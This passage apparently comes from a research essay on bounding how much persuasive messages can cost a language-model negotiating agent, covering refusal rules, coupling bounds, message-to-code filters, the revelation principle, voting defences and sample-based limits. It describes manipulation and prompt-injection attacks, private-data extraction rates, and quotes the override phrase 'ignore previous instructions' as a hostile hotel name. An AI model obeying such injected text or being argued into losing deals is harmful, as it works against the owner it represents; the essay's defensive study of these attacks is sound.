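The agent's loss is still bounded in such cases, but the maximum depends on the estimate. If messages can push the estimated cost at most 10 below the true cost, the agent can lose at most 10. The owner can reduce the maximum loss to zero by entering the correct cost and not letting the conversation change it. The figure also has to be current. In 30% of Liu's situations, the client tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements reached after such a change met the old limit but not the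 new one.

### Agents that messages can barely move

Another approach is to let messages influence the agent, but only slightly. Suppose that, after any given sequence of moves, no message can shift the agent's choice probabilities by more than *e*. The measure of the shift is *total variation*, the largest change in the probability of any set of choices. For an agent that can only accept or refuse, this is simply the change in its probability of accepting. If the agent makes *d* decisions and its payoffs span a range of *R*, then

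talk-induced loss ≤ *d* · *e* · *R*

The proof uses a technique called coupling, which runs two random processes side by side on the same random draws.

1. Take any talking opponent and build the silent one that makes the same moves, as before. Play one game with each.
2. At the agent's first decision, use one random number for both games. If the agent accepts with probability 0.03 after the message and 0.02 in silence, draw a number between 0 and 1. It accepts in the talking game if the number is below 0.03 and in the silent game if it is below 0.02. Its choices differ only when the number falls between the two, which happens with probability 0.01.
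3. If the choices agree, the two opponents respond with the same moves, and the agent reaches its next decision with the same moves behind it. The choices again differ with probability at most *e*.
4. Over *d* decisions, the games therefore diverge with probability at most *d* · *e*. If they never diverge, the payoffs are equal. If they do, the payoffs differ by at most *R*.

In the 100-split, the agent's payoff can be anything from −30 to 70, so *R* is 100. With ten decisions and an *e* of 0.01, talking can cost the agent at most 10. (The exact chance of divergence is at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, which lowers the limit slightly.)

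The agent's own messages also count as decisions, since the opponent can react to them. A language model gives different replies to different questions, so an agent that chats freely will break the condition even if the messages it reads never affect its moves. To meet the condition, it would have to stay silent or choose from a few stock replies in a way that hardly depends on what it has read.

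This limit is uninformative for the agent that accepts 5 after one argument. The argument raises its probability of accepting from 0 to 1, so *e* is 1 and the limit is 100, the whole range of payoffs. This is true even though a million other messages have no effect on the agent. Testing those messages can't show that *e* is small, because *e* covers every possible message, including the untested ones.

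The limit is weak even at ordinary levels of sensitivity. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the replayed games of Lorè and colleagues imply an *e* of at least 0.129. Over ten decisions, the formula then gives a maximum loss larger than the whole payoff range, and the exact version gives a maximum of about 75% of that range.

An owner can keep *e* small by having a fixed rule that ignores messages make each decision 99% of the time, and the language model make it the other 1%. This works whatever the model does, but it removes most of the benefit of talking. In the stag hunt, for example, a self-interested partner will never cooperate with an agent that responds to promises only 1% of the time.

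### Turning text into a few codes

A filter can let an agent respond strongly to messages while keeping the number of possible messages small. It converts whatever the opponent writes into one of a few codes, and the agent sees only the code.

Suppose an agent in the 100-split sees an offer between 0 and 100 and one of eight codes, such as "no message", "asks for a quick answer" or "says this is the final offer". The 30 whole-number shares from 0 to 29 are below its cost, so accepting would lose money in only 240 situations. Researchers can test each one 1,000 times. If the agent never accepts, they can be 95% confident that its chance of accepting is below 0.85% in all 240. It can lose at most 30, so its average loss against any opponent is at most about 0.25. The tests also cover the worst silent opponent, because "no message" is one of the codes.

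Longer negotiations also require restricting what the agent sees, because ten rounds with 101 offers and eight codes allow about 10²⁹ different histories. If the agent sees only the round number and the current offer and code, there are 8,080 situations, and an algorithm can find the worst opponent for the agent by working backwards from the last round.

Such filters exist, though their designers built them mainly to stop hidden instructions. Jacob and colleagues divide the work between two language models. The first reads untrusted text but can't act. It can send the second, which does act, only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a preset list. When the agent is shopping, the first model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is, and the second model sees only the median scores. A number can't carry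 a command from a review, and injected instructions never succeeded in any of the three applications they tested.

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for conversations between agents about travel, property and insurance. A language model rewrites each incoming message as a form with fields such as the price per night. An ordinary program then deletes anything that isn't a permitted value and replaces names with labels. If a hotel calls itself "ignore previous instructions", the agent receives only "hotel_3". A message may still manipulate the model that fills in the form, but the program checks that model's output, so the worst result is a wrong but valid form. For GPT-5, this filter and a companion filter for private data together reduced the success rate of manipulation attempts from 60% to 3%.

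A false star rating is still a valid star rating, so Abdelnabi and colleagues go too far when they argue that manipulation then "has no channel through which to arrive". In the 100-split, a false "cost of the work: 5" would pass through a numeric field as easily as the true figure. Jacob and colleagues explicitly exclude misleading information from the attacks they try to prevent. A filter can stop an agent from reacting to wording, but the agent can still make a bad deal because it believes a false number.

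These filters also allow too many messages for the worst case to be calculated exactly. The forms have 112 to 217 fields, and even 100 yes-or-no fields would allow about 10³⁰ messages. A shorter form makes the calculation easier but leaves out more of what an honest counterpart might want to say, such as an offer to repair a scratch before delivery.

*Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) proposes a more permissive filter, in which an isolated language model reads each message and can block, for example, an angry tone if the agent's model tends to give in to anger. This preserves more of the conversation, but approved messages still reach the agent as free text, so there are far too many possible messages to check.

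The companion filter of Abdelnabi and colleagues limits what an opponent can draw out of the agent. It simplifies the user's data before the agent receives it, so a home address becomes "the Paris area". The filter has no access to the conversation, so the opponent can't manipulate it into revealing more. In the travel tests, attempts to extract private data from GPT-5 succeeded 89% of the time without filters, 29% with this filter alone, 21% with only the message filter, and 8% with both.

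A reservation price could have similar protection if it were stored only in the refusal rule, because the language model couldn't state a number it was never given. But a patient opponent could still find the price by making higher offers until one was accepted, so this would hide it only from opponents who can't find it without asking.

### How many messages an equilibrium needs

Game theorists have shown that players need few messages. Forges (1986), in *An approach to communication equilibria*, and Myerson (1986) studied games in which players communicate through a mediator, a neutral party that receives private reports and gives private advice. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) restate the main result in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*. If players can reach an outcome in a Nash equilibrium using some system of communication, however rich, they can also reach it when each player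 tells the mediator only what it has privately seen and done, and the mediator tells each player only which move to make. With this simpler communication, there is an equilibrium that produces the same outcome and in which every player reports honestly and follows the advice.

This is the *revelation principle* for communication. In the version of the 100-split where only the opponent knows whether the work costs 0, 30 or 60, the opponent needs just three messages to report the cost. The mediator needs just two, "accept" and "refuse", to advise the agent about an offer.

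The proof starts by giving each player a personal assistant. The player tells the assistant everything it knows, and the assistant conducts the original long conversation as the player would have, then recommends a move. Because the assistant is carrying out the player's own best strategy, the player has no reason to lie to it or disobey it. One new mediator then takes over the roles of all the assistants and the original mediator. Each player now has fewer ways to deviate than before, because it no longer controls its assistant, so honesty and obedience are still optimal.

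The principle reduces the messages players need, but they can still send others. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) points out that the equilibrium must hold whatever message a player tries, including a lie or silence. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) uses the principle to describe equilibria by the moves they lead to, without listing any messages.

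Forges (1990), in *Universal Mechanisms*, showed that plain conversation with a finite set of messages can replace any mediator if there are at least four players. This result doesn't cover a negotiation between an agent and one opponent, which has only two players.

The principle can also fail under sequential equilibrium, a stricter requirement that players behave sensibly even after events that should never happen. Sugaya and Wolitzky give an example in which the mediator needs one extra message, a promise to almost certainly ignore whatever a player reports later. Without this message, a player who had made a punishable mistake would hide it, and the other players would have no reason to believe it had happened and punish it. The principle still holds for several important classes of games, including those with one player and a mediator.

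None of this limits the damage that messages can do to a particular language model. In equilibrium, two messages that carry the same information are interchangeable. The argument in the 100-split carries no information about the cost, so a strategic agent would treat it like silence, but the weak agent accepts 5 after hearing it. The proof doesn't help either, because if it were applied to a fixed language model, the assistant would have to behave exactly as the model does, so it would still read the original text and fall for the argument. The revelation principle can help a designer decide how few codes a filter needs, but only the filter can stop the agent from reacting to the wording.

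### Voting among many senders

An agent that hears from many sources can base its decision on what most of them support. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a guarantee for small neural networks that share observations while gathering food or managing stock. Each agent learns to act on a random pair of messages. When deployed, it computes an action for every possible pair, then takes the most common action or, if actions are numbers, the median.

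Eight incoming messages form 28 pairs. If an attacker controls two of the messages, 15 pairs contain only honest messages. That is more than half, so the median must lie between two actions recommended by honest pairs, whatever the attacker writes. If the attacker controls three messages, only ten pairs are entirely honest and the guarantee no longer holds. An agent that used one message at a time could tolerate three dishonest messages, but it would learn less from the honest senders.

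In the experiments, protected agents did about as well with one or two attackers as with none. Unprotected agents sometimes did worse than agents that couldn't communicate.

More recent work applies similar ideas to language models:

- Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, had seven models solve problems together, one of them malicious. Each model scores the others' answers itself and discards a set number of the worst ones that score below its own. On 30 common-sense questions, with every model connected to every other, average accuracy stayed at 69.5%. It fell from 69.0% to 14.3% with an older method that trusted the confidence each model claimed to have.
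- *PRA-RAG* (2026) protects a model that answers questions from retrieved documents. It compares answers based on different subsets of the documents. With ten documents taken two at a time, its guarantee covers two poisoned documents but not three.
- *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds random noise to the numbers that agents report and measures how stable the resulting decision is. If the leading decision wins at least 90% of the time and the next at most 10%, the guarantee covers changes of up to 1.28 times the noise level. A liar could easily report something much further from the truth.

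The first two guarantees depend on how many sources are honest, so neither helps an agent that faces a single counterpart. Sun and colleagues require fewer than half of the messages to be corrupt, which means that a lone message can't be corrupt. Eight messages from one opponent don't count as eight votes, because the same party wrote them all. Lee and colleagues also work with questions that have right answers, which a model can check for itself, whereas a share of 45 isn't right or wrong in that way.

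Another kind of guarantee covers a single text with a few altered pieces. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) describes a defence that gets many answers to a prompt, each from a random selection of its pieces. Suppose each selection keeps 10 of 100 pieces and an attacker has altered two. With probability ρ = 0.81, a selection contains neither altered piece, and the answer is the same as without the attack. In the worst case, the attacker controls the other 19% of answers. The most common answer is therefore safe if its share exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2(1 − ρ), or 0.38. (The paper prints the threshold as 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by 1 and would approve answers that an attacker could change.) With seven altered pieces, no lead is large enough. An opponent in a negotiation writes every word of its message, so this guarantee doesn't apply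 there.

Voting can still help indirectly by supplying the number a refusal rule needs. A buyer that takes the median price from nine independent shops doesn't have to believe the seller about what a product is worth. The seller would have to corrupt five of the shops to set the median wherever it liked.

### Limits for a sample of opponents

Some limits come from testing rather than the agent's design. If 1,000 opponents drawn at random from some population all fail to get an agent to accept a deal below its reservation price, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.3% of that population would succeed in a single game. In the 100-split, where the agent can lose at most 30, its average loss from such deals is then below 0.09, with the same confidence.

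*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to certify that a model will handle non-adversarial variations of a prompt correctly, up to a stated failure rate. The certificate depends on inequalities that bound how much a random quantity's true behaviour is likely to differ from its behaviour in a sample.

A limit estimated from a sample of customers is useful to a company whose future customers will resemble that sample. It doesn't cover an opponent that searches for a weakness. Once somebody finds a damaging argument and shares it, the population has changed and the old limit no longer applies.

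### Reporting a lower and an upper bound together

An agent's exploitability lies between the largest loss a search has found and the smallest upper limit anyone has proved. Readers need both numbers, along with how much effort went into the search and the assumptions the proof relies on.

Researchers should report the lower bound with their search budget: how many candidate opponents they tried, how many games each played, which model wrote the messages, and what information the search could use. They should also measure the bound on new games and allow for luck. Suppose that in each of 20 new games, the best of 60 candidates makes its argument and offers 5, and the agent accepts every time. Then, with 95% confidence, the agent accepts at least 86% of the time, so its average loss against this opponent is at least 21.5.

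The table gives invented but consistent results for four agents in a 100-split with one message and one offer, measured from no deal.

| Agent | Largest loss found | Proved upper bound | Assumption behind the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.5 | 30 | Shares can't be negative |
| Refusal rule with a fixed cost | 0 | 0 | The owner entered the right cost |
| Refusal rule with a cost that messages can change | 6 | 10 | Messages lower the estimate by 10 at most |
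| Filter with eight codes | 0 | 0.25, with 95% confidence | The agent sees only the code and the offer |

Talk-induced loss needs more care because it is the difference between two worst losses, *L* against all opponents and *L*₀ against silent ones. Subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't produce a bound of either kind. The correct range is

lower bound on *L* − upper bound on *L*₀ ≤ talk-induced loss ≤ upper bound on *L* − lower bound on *L*₀

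For the unprotected agent, *L* is between 21.5 and 30. A silent opponent has only 30 harmful offers to choose from. If the agent refuses each of them 1,000 times, *L*₀ is between 0 and about 0.2, so the talk-induced loss is between 21.3 and 30. Without tests against silent opponents, *L*₀ could be as high as 30, and the researchers couldn't rule out that talk made no difference.

It would help to report the lower bound at several points in the search, such as after 10, 60 and 600 candidates. If it is still rising at the end, the true figure is probably higher. If it has levelled off, the agent may have no worse weakness, or the search may be stuck.

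When the bounds are far apart, more searching can raise only the lower bound, and reducing the upper bound usually requires changing the agent. For GPT-5.2 in the 100-split of Wang and colleagues, the bounds were about 13 and 30. Adding a few lines of code to refuse any share below 30 would reduce both bounds to zero, although a persuasive opponent could still leave the model with none of the surplus.
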